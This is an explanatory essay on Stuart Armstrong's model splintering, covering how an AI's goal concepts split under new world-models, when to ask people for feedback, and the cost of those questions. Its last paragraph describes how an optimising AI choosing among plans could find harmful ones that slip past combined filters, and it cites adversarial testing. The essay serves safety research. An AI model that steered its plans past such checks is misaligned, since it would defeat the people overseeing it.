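Armstrong's work on model splintering suggests leaving the hard cases to people. Splintering occurs when an AI moves to a new model in which the features that defined an old goal no longer apply, or could apply in several ways. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he places such changes on a continuum, ranging from whether a car painted a new colour is still a car to extreme ontology changes, where it's "really not clear what to do".

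A refactoring of an old rule is a new rule that gives the same verdict in every situation the old model could describe, as full stability requires. An old rule usually has many refactorings. The concept has survived if all the reasonably simple ones agree about the situations the AI will meet, and it has splintered if they disagree. Only simple rules count, because one can always contrive a refactoring that makes an exception for a single new body. Armstrong does not specify how simple a rule must be or how much disagreement is too much, so splintering is a matter of degree.

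He proposes that an AI should become more cautious as its goal splinters, and that this is a good time to ask for human feedback. His formal work shows that the AI must compare its new model with the one in which people originally defined the goal.

Suppose an AI learned "alive" from 1940 hospital records that listed only circulation. It would naturally keep using circulation in a 2026 hospital, and if it then learned to measure brain function, it would naturally keep the same rule. Neither step would give anyone a reason to question the rule. But if someone could go back and take both measurements on the 1940 patients, they would find that circulation and brain function fitted the records about equally well. An AI that checked only its latest step would have chosen the circulatory criterion without anyone noticing that brain function was an alternative.

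Asking people works best when the AI is confused but they are not. If a molecular model leaves an AI unsure whether Anna, asleep in bed, is a living human, any nurse can answer. The same is true of a patient awake on ECMO. Brain death is different because people disagree about it, so the answer depends on whom the AI asks. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have not expressed in enough detail from preferences that are themselves underdefined, and he accepts that feedback alone cannot resolve the second kind. For suspended animation and cryopreservation, people could at least decide whether to permit the plan, even if they could not agree on whether its subjects would be alive.

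Asking people could cause long delays. If an AI considers 10,000 plans a day and the concept splits in 1% of them, people have to answer 100 questions a day. They will be tempted to answer hastily or to let the AI answer for them. To reduce the number of questions, the AI could reject by default any plan that would move more than a million people into a disputed condition, and ask only if someone wants an exception. Most of the false alarms would then lead the AI to drop a plan without taking up people's time.

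The detector misses harms when the AI does not notice that the concept has split. Armstrong points out that an idealised learner, which considers every possible program and adjusts their probabilities as evidence arrives, could move from classical to quantum physics without noticing anything unusual. Better prediction therefore doesn't guarantee a warning. The coffins would probably not trigger one either, since they give no reason to doubt that the people inside are alive.

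The builders could combine remedies and reject any plan that at least one of them flags. Suppose a strict count misses 10% of harmful plans and a boundary rule misses 20%. If the misses are independent, only 2% of harmful plans get past both. But an AI that considered a million harmful plans would still find 20,000 that passed, and it would choose among these by how well they served its goal. So tests on randomly chosen plans would be weak evidence about the plans the AI proposes. The builders would have to test the combination by searching hard for harmful plans that pass it, as Redwood Research did with its injury classifier.
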